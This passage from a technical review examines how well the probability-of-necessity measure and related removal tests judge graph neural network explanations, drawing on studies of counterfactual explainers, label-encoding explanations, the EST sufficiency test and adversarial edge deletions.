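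Kosan and colleagues also measured PN for explainers that aim to preserve predictions, such as GNNExplainer, by removing one to ten edges. They present these results only as curves and describe the values as low, though PN rose as they removed more edges. PN was lowest on datasets with large graphs, where ten edges are a small part of the input. Retraining a network on the remaining edges usually restored most of its accuracy, which suggests that the graphs contained a lot of duplicate evidence. Kosan and colleagues conclude that the explainers barely capture the real cause of the predictions, but duplicate evidence would also produce a low PN even if the explanations were correct.

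In the 2023 results, the method with the higher flip rate sometimes but not always had the larger share of correct edges. On Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, CF-GNNExplainer flipped more predictions than CF², and a larger share of its deleted edges belonged to the planted shapes. On BA-Shapes, CF² flipped more predictions (75% compared with 63%), but only 69% of its deleted edges were in a planted house, compared with 92% for CF-GNNExplainer. The standard deviation printed beside the 75% is impossibly large for a proportion, so this result may contain an error.

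For one molecule in the same study, RCExplainer flipped the prediction by deleting a single bond, while CF² flipped it by deleting three, which removed the whole nitro group. Smaller changes are usually preferred, which favors RCExplainer, but the chemists whom Kosan and colleagues consulted preferred CF²'s explanation. PN is the same for both explanations because both deletions flip the prediction.

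### What random deletions achieve

A PN of 50% is hard to judge without knowing how often removing an arbitrary subgraph would flip the prediction. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) provides this comparison for self-explainable networks by removing each network's explanation and, separately, a random subgraph of the same size. The paper's measure, Fid+, equals PN here because all four datasets have two classes, so any change of class makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

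The table shows six of their 14 combinations of network and dataset. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain, and PIGNN comes in two versions, P and T:

| Dataset | Network | PN of the explanation | PN of a random subgraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBBP | PIGNN, version P | 33% | 22% |
| MUTAG | GISST | 50% | 38% |
| MUTAG | PIGNN, version P | 42% | 52% |
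| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN, version T | 58% | 56% |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN, version P | 1% | 50% |
| BA-MultiShapes | PIGNN, version P | 54% | 54% |

In seven of the 14 combinations, the random subgraph had a PN at least as high as the explanation's. The highest PN of any explanation was 58%, only two points above the random result. The 33% on BBBP is better evidence of a good explanation, because random removal flipped only 22% of predictions. The figures for MUTAG are much less reliable, because the test set contained only a tenth of its 188 molecules, so each test molecule changes PN by about five points.

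The last row of the table suggests that PN sometimes measures only the balance between classes. For this network on BA-MultiShapes, the prediction changed for 54% of graphs whether Christiansen and colleagues removed the explanation, removed a random subgraph, kept only the explanation or kept only a random subgraph. The figure didn't vary across five training runs. This would happen if the network put every altered graph in the same class and 54% of the intact graphs belonged to the other.

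A random subgraph isn't a perfect baseline, because scattered deletions do extra damage that could cause some of its flips. Random subgraphs that are as connected as the explanations would make the comparison fairer.

The baseline also differs greatly between datasets. *Beyond Edge Deletion* reports that random edits changed 95.74% of predictions on the image dataset MSRC, while CF² changed 90.94%. On Fingerprint, random edits changed only 0.09% and CF² changed 24.52%, so CF²'s result is more impressive there even though its score is lower.

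### Explainers in 2026

In recent comparisons, explainers that can add edges as well as delete them have the highest flip rates. These rates aren't PN values, but they show how poorly a flip rate can track whether an explanation is correct. In *A Comparative Study*, the baseline that tries combinations of up to two deletions and two additions flipped the prediction for every graph in four artificial datasets. It flipped between 44% and 65% in three real datasets, where it often ran out of time. CF² flipped fewer on all seven, from 79% on BA-2Motifs to 1% on a set of Twitter messages.

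The study also measured what share of the changed edges touched the planted shape. On BA-4Motifs, an artificial dataset with four classes, CF² had the lowest flip rate of the six methods, 61%, but the highest share of changes touching the shape, 97%. RSGG-CE, which generates altered graphs with a neural network, flipped every prediction, but only 27% of its changes touched the shape. These shares cover only the graphs that each method flipped, which favours a method that succeeds mainly on easy cases.

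More edits generally make a prediction more likely to flip, as *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* points out. GCFExplainer, which looks for changes that work across many graphs, flipped every prediction on all seven datasets in *A Comparative Study*. On the real datasets, it needed about 17 or 18 edits per graph, while the graphs have about 19 to 25 edges on average.

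Bechtoldt and Bender's own explainer, GDCE-I, can also change atoms and bond types. It keeps the altered graphs similar to real ones by using a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into realistic data. When every explainer was tested on the same network, GDCE-I flipped between 85% and nearly 100% of predictions on four datasets, while CF² flipped 19% to 76%.

Bechtoldt and Bender also checked each flip with a second, separately trained network. On Mutagenicity, an explainer called XPlore flipped 92% of the first network's predictions, but the second network changed its prediction for only 64% of those graphs. The second network changed its prediction for 82% of the graphs whose predictions CF² flipped. Bechtoldt and Bender regard unconfirmed flips as signs that the explainer exploited a quirk of the first network. However, a correct explanation could also fail this check if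 it identified something only the first network had learned.

Recent evidence on PN is scarcer for explainers that don't search for flips. *Measuring What Matters* tests eight of them, including GNNExplainer, on 100 predictions per task, but it measures pertinence, compactness and stability, not PN. It leaves out SubgraphX, partly because of software licence restrictions.

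## What a changed prediction says about the network's reasons

If removing the marked part of a graph changes the predicted class, then the prediction depends on that part for this input and this method of removal. The researcher can be sure of this because they ran the same network with and without the part. The change doesn't show how the network used the part, whether other parts mattered just as much, or whether the network follows the same rule on other inputs.

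### One flip, three different rules

Suppose a molecule has 31 bonds and a single nitro group, which contains its only oxygen atoms. An explainer marks the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. Three made-up networks all predict that the molecule is mutagenic, each by its own rule:

| The network predicts "mutagenic" if it finds | Delete the marked bonds | Delete two carbon–hydrogen bonds | Acetone | Decane |
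| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nitrogen bonded to two oxygens | Flip | No flip | Non-mutagenic | Non-mutagenic |
| An oxygen with exactly one neighbour | Flip | No flip | Mutagenic | Non-mutagenic |
| More than 30 bonds | Flip | Flip | Non-mutagenic | Mutagenic |

PN is 1 for all three networks, although only the first detects nitro groups. The second responds to a kind of oxygen that acetone, a common solvent, also contains. The third responds only to size, so it classifies decane, a simple hydrocarbon with 31 bonds, as mutagenic. Deleting two other bonds reveals that the third network relies on size, but the first two networks give the same results in both deletion tests and can only be told apart by testing a different molecule.

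A high PN over many molecules can exclude some of the possible rules. Under the size rule, deleting two bonds flips a prediction only if the molecule has 31 or 32 bonds, so a PN near 100% on molecules of many sizes would rule out the size rule. But if every one-neighbour oxygen in the test set belonged to a nitro group, the first two rules would give the same PN no matter how many molecules the researcher tested.

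To find out how the network used the bonds, we have to examine the computation between input and output, as mechanistic interpretability aims to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define that field's explanations as "causal-mechanistic", among other things. A removal test is also causal, but it measures only how changing the input changes the output.

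### Explanations that only encode the answer

A self-explainable network can give a necessary explanation that has nothing to do with its reasons for the prediction. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains up to 100 randomly connected red and blue nodes, and its label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Each graph also has one green node and one violet node, both unconnected. Because these two nodes are in every graph, they provide no evidence about the label.

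A self-explainable network can still classify every graph correctly while selecting only green and violet nodes. Its selecting part selects the green node if the graph has at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier receives only the selected node and outputs "negative" for green, "positive" for violet and a probability of 0.5 for anything else.

In a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, the network selects the green node and correctly predicts "negative". A user who sees the green node as the explanation learns nothing about the comparison that decided the class. Swapping green and violet in both parts of the network would keep the predictions the same but reverse the explanations.

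The green node nevertheless passes both removal tests. If an evaluator deletes it, the selecting part has no green node to pass on, and the classifier's output moves to 0.5. Azzolin and colleagues count this as a changed prediction. If the evaluator keeps only the green node, there are zero red and zero blue nodes, which is a tie. The network selects green in a tie, so the prediction is still "negative". (The violet node fails this second test, because the same tie makes the network look for a green node that isn't there.)

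The classifier depends on the green node, so the removal test's result is correct. But the node is like a card that a judge hands to a clerk after deciding a case in private. The clerk reads the verdict from the card's color, green or violet, and couldn't announce it without the card, but the card wasn't a reason for the verdict.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a network can be an optimal solution for GSAT and four other self-explainable designs. The proof assumes that the graph fully determines its label, that the network selects or rejects each node completely, and that every graph contains the same set of nodes to choose from, one per class. The training objectives reward accurate predictions and, in various ways, small or uninformative selections. Selecting a single node that encodes the class achieves both. The theorem shows that training can end this way, but it doesn't establish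 that this is the usual outcome.

The problem is older than self-explainable GNNs. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) considers models that learn to select features for a second model. It proves that, when the labels contain no noise, the choice of a single feature can be enough to convey the class. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* uses conditional dependence to formally define the predictive power that an explanation has beyond the values it contains. In RBGV, all of the predictive power is of this kind, because the green node has the same features in every graph and only the network's selection of it is informative.

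PN catches this error in ordinary networks. If a GNN counts red and blue nodes directly and an explainer marks the green node, deleting that node leaves the counts and the prediction unchanged, so PN is 0. PN misses the error when the network itself selects the explanation and then predicts from it. Tan and colleagues' original results aren't affected because they concern explainers of ordinary networks that were already trained.

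### How many of these explanations the tests reject

Azzolin and colleagues also show that a developer can deliberately induce such explanations, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. This gave them a supply of explanations known to be unfaithful, which they used to compare faithfulness tests. Their measure is the rejection ratio, the share of explanations that a test marks as unfaithful:

$$\text{RejRatio} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,R)\in D}\ \max_{G'}\ \mathbf{1}\left[G' \text{ counts against } R\right]$$

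D is the set of graphs G with their explanations R, and G′ is an altered graph that the test allows. An altered graph counts against the explanation if the prediction changes in a sufficiency test or stays the same in a necessity test. A test rejects an explanation if it finds one such graph, and tests that sample their alterations get 50 attempts per graph. A perfect test would reject every explanation in D.

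The table gives the range across GSAT, DIR and SMGNN, which are self-explainable networks. MNISTsp contains images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, and the explanations mark background patches. SST2P contains short texts labelled by sentiment, and the explanations mark a comma or a full stop. The explanations for the MUTAG molecules mark hydrogen atoms for one class and carbon atoms for the other, although neither element's frequency indicates the class.

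| Dataset | Fidelity+ (delete the explanation) | Fidelity− (keep only the explanation) | EST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RBGV | 15–27% | 12–32% | 48–49% |
| MNISTsp | 38–58% | 65–93% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 4–5% | 21–70% | 94–97% |
| SST2P | 9–44% | 8–51% | 49–62% |

Fidelity+ does worst on MUTAG, where it accepts at least 95% of explanations that reveal nothing about the network's reasons. This may be partly because it deletes so much of the molecule. Removing the carbon atoms from an organic molecule removes most of its structure, so a changed prediction is unsurprising whatever the network based its original prediction on.

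PN wasn't among the tests, but computing it involves deleting the same part of the graph as for Fidelity+, so the rejection ratio for Fidelity+ is roughly 1 − PN. The match isn't exact because Azzolin and colleagues also count a prediction as changed when it becomes very uncertain, for example when a probability falls between 0.4 and 0.6, while only a change of class counts for PN. A rejection ratio of 5% therefore means that PN is at most 95%.

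Their other figures make it possible to work out how much lower. On MUTAG, deleting the explanation changed the class probabilities by an average of 0.69 for SMGNN, 0.70 for DIR and 0.79 for GSAT. With two classes, the probability can change by at most 0.5 without a flip and by at most 1 with one. If D is the average change, then:

$$D \leq PN + 0.5\,(1 - PN), \quad\text{so}\quad PN \geq 2D - 1$$

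PN is therefore at least 38% for SMGNN, 40% for DIR and 58% for GSAT. Even 38% would be a respectable score in some published comparisons. On RBGV, the average change is between 0.42 and 0.50, about what would be expected when confident predictions move to 0.5. PN on RBGV could be almost any value, depending on which side of 0.5 the trained classifier's outputs happen to fall.

### A stricter test of sufficiency

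EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is the score that Azzolin and colleagues propose instead. It keeps the explanation, removes other nodes and edges in many combinations, and records the largest change in the network's output:

$$EST(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\left(f(G),\ f(G')\right)$$

Here f is the whole network, including its selecting part, and d measures the difference between two outputs. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the evaluator samples altered graphs. Each one keeps the explanation and about half of the remaining nodes, then about half of the remaining edges between them. Taking the maximum difference instead of the average prevents many small changes in the output from hiding a large one.

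The graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes shows why EST works and why it still misses many cases. The altered graph always contains the green node, and the prediction changes if more blue than red nodes remain. The probability of this is about 1.8%, so 50 samples give a 59% chance of exposing the explanation. With 70 red and 30 blue nodes, the chance is below 0.1%. This fits the rejection ratio of about half on RBGV and explains why more samples help only slowly. For GSAT on that dataset, a larger budget raised the ratio to about 65%.

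A test could also get a high rejection ratio by rejecting everything. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues constructed explanations that contain everything relevant, such as all the red nodes of a negative RBGV graph. Deleting blue nodes from such a graph cannot change which colour is more common. EST rejected at most 7% of these sound explanations. A test that swaps in the complement of another graph rejected between 35% and 93% of them, so its 99% rejection of the bad explanations on MUTAG is much less impressive.

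EST has two acknowledged weaknesses. Its altered graphs may be unlike the training data, so it can reject a faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider wrongly rejecting a faithful explanation less harmful than leading a user to trust a misleading one. EST also can't detect irrelevant additions to an explanation, and an explanation that includes the whole graph always passes.

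### What ordinary training produces

Networks can also learn to encode labels without anyone intending it. Azzolin and colleagues trained the same three designs with their usual objectives, choosing settings that favoured small explanations. On RBGV, SMGNN classified 98.9% of graphs correctly, and EST rejected 87% of its explanations. The example explanations shown in the paper mark green and violet nodes. On MNISTsp, SMGNN reached 86.8% accuracy while marking background patches, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations.

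Results varied by network and dataset. On MNISTsp, GSAT marked the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. On SST2P, SMGNN marked emotional words, and EST rejected 4.3% of its explanations. DIR could select only a tenth of each text, and it marked punctuation and common function words but still classified 82.5% of the texts correctly. GSAT marked whole texts, so EST rejected none of its explanations.

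DIR normally selects a fixed share of each graph as the explanation, and on RBGV Azzolin and colleagues cut that share from 50% to 1%. A subgraph that small can't contain enough red and blue nodes to show which colour is more common, so encoding the answer was almost the only way for the network to stay accurate. Azzolin and colleagues didn't report Fidelity+ for any of these networks, so the experiment shows that label encoding occurs in ordinary training, but not how often PN would fail to detect it there.

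### Why perfect faithfulness is uninformative in ordinary networks

An ordinary GNN has no separate selecting part that could encode the answer, but its explanations can face another limit. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if every change to it affects the output and no change to the rest of the graph does. They proved in 2025 that, for injective networks, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's class is the whole graph. For a node's class, it is every part of the graph from which messages can reach that node.

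Suppose an explanation leaves out one bond. Deleting that bond produces a different graph, which an injective network must represent differently, and the class probabilities change. The explanation is therefore not strictly sufficient. The same argument applies to every other bond, so a strictly faithful explanation must include them all.

This argument does not depend on the network's learned weights. A network that predicts mutagenicity and one that predicts solubility would have the same strictly faithful explanation for a given molecule, so the explanation would give no information about what either had learned. Injectivity is not an unusual property, since a GNN needs it to match the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that how finely a network can distinguish graphs trades off against how informative its perfectly faithful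 explanations can be.

In practice, one can accept an explanation that is faithful enough and much smaller than the graph. This compromise is built into PN, which counts only changes to the predicted class. If three bonds decide the class and 28 others each shift its probability by a thousandth, an explanation that marks only the three can still have perfect PN and PS scores.

The theorem doesn't apply to self-explainable networks whose classifier receives only the selected subgraph. Deleting an edge outside that subgraph has no effect on the output, provided that the network still selects the same subgraph afterwards. Many designs don't fully exclude the unselected edges. Some give them a small weight instead of zero, for example, so information from the rest of the graph still reaches the classifier.

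Azzolin and colleagues tried to repair such leaks, with mixed results. Forcing exact zeros raised the RAGE network's faithfulness on the BBBP molecules from 33 to 46, but reduced GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92% to 53%. Exact zeros also bring a network closer to the conditions of the 2026 theorem, which assumes that the network selects or rejects each node completely. Separating the two parts allows a small, strictly faithful explanation, but it also allows the label to be encoded.

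### Necessary subgraphs and adversarial changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. On graphs, the alteration may be a few added or deleted edges. Counterfactual explainers also search for small changes that flip a prediction, so *ATEX-CF* uses adversarial attack methods to find candidate edges for its explanations.

*Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence* (Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack could compete with explainers on PN, which the paper calls necessity. It restricted Nettack, an established attack on node classification, to deleting edges within three steps of the target node. On BA-Shapes, Nettack had a higher PN than CF² when both deleted few edges.

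The explainer did better in graph classification, where Mohammadi and colleagues compared GCFExplainer with a different attack, Meta Attack, on the Mutagenicity dataset. GCFExplainer found similar graphs with the opposite prediction for more of the molecules, and its graphs differed less from the originals. These measures aren't PN scores, and each comparison used a single dataset, so the study supports only the conclusion that a method designed to cause errors can match or beat an explainer on PN on at least one standard benchmark.

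The same study found that CF²'s PN ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 depending on the network's accuracy and how the researchers prepared the data. This variation could be larger than many of the differences between explainers.

Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the two differ in their relation to the true label and in how close they must stay to the original input. Only an adversarial example has to produce a wrong prediction. If replacing a nitro group with hydrogen made a compound harmless and the network predicted "non-mutagenic", the flip would be correct. If the network made the same prediction after the compound lost only an irrelevant bond, the flip would be an error. PN counts both flips equally. Many complements don't correspond to any real compound, so there is often no true label to show whether a flip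 was correct.

Lucic and colleagues distinguish attacks from explanations by intent, since an attack is meant to fool the model and an explanation is meant to explain it. To support their claim that CF-GNNExplainer's deletions are informative, they check whether the deleted edges belong to the planted shapes. This check is sensible, but it requires knowing in advance which edges are correct.

An adversarial deletion can still faithfully show a weakness in the network. If removing one citation changes a paper's predicted field, the prediction depended on that citation, however trivial it may seem. This helps someone who wants to know how fragile the prediction is. It misleads only if the user takes the citation as typical of what the network generally relies on.

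### The claim that PN tests

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores disagree because they are based on different interpretations of the same explanation. A set of marked features doesn't come with a statement of what it means, so one reader may take it to mean that the prediction depends on those features, and another that those features are enough to support the prediction. To judge the explanation's accuracy, the two readers would check different things.

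To make these claims explicit, Shanklin and colleagues describe each of eight published scores by which altered inputs it uses, how it evaluates the model's response and how it combines the results. The scores fall into three groups. The first tests whether importance values predict how much the output changes. The second tests whether disturbing the marked features changes the output. The third tests whether the marked features can support the prediction, or whether the prediction holds when everything else is changed.

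PN isn't one of the eight, but it fits the second group, called "dependence". That group includes comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's score after the explanation is removed. If the score is 1 when the network predicts the original class and 0 otherwise, the average drop is PN. PN therefore tests the claim that the network would have predicted a different class without this part of the graph, with the rest unchanged.

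Necessity is the right claim to test when someone wants to know what would change a decision, or whether a decision depended on something it shouldn't have. A developer who suspects that a network relies on chlorine can delete the chlorine atoms and see whether the prediction flips. A flip confirms the dependence under that deletion. If the prediction doesn't flip, the network may still rely on chlorine, because other evidence may have been enough for the same class.

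Removal tests can also screen out poor explanations. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) uses one to check gradient saliency, which ranks edges by how sensitive the output is to them. The test masks the top 10% of edges within two steps of each node and combines the resulting drop in confidence with a sufficiency score. It then subtracts the score of randomly chosen edges. A positive result means only that the method identifies more predictive edges than guessing does. An explainer that fails to meet this modest standard gives users little reason to trust its output.

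The choice of test matters most when an explanation has legal consequences. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors for the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values divides the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors would.

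Suppose the applicant's score is 3.5 above the limit for approval. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would reverse the refusal, but correcting the late payments alone would not. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, a removal test on single factors would identify an error worth disputing, while the Shapley-based notice would leave it out. Testing the notice's two reasons together wouldn't reveal the omission, because correcting both lowers the score by 5.5, which also reverses the refusal.

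The notices are also meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders disclose the grounds for their decisions, so the rules forbid a lender to leave out a principal reason. A removal test is poorly suited to enforcing this rule. Late payments added 3 points to the score, but removing them alone does not reverse the decision, so a lender who reported only factors that do reverse it could omit them. Shanklin and colleagues also consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is unfavourable. When both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a lender who tested one factor at a time would have grounds to report neither.
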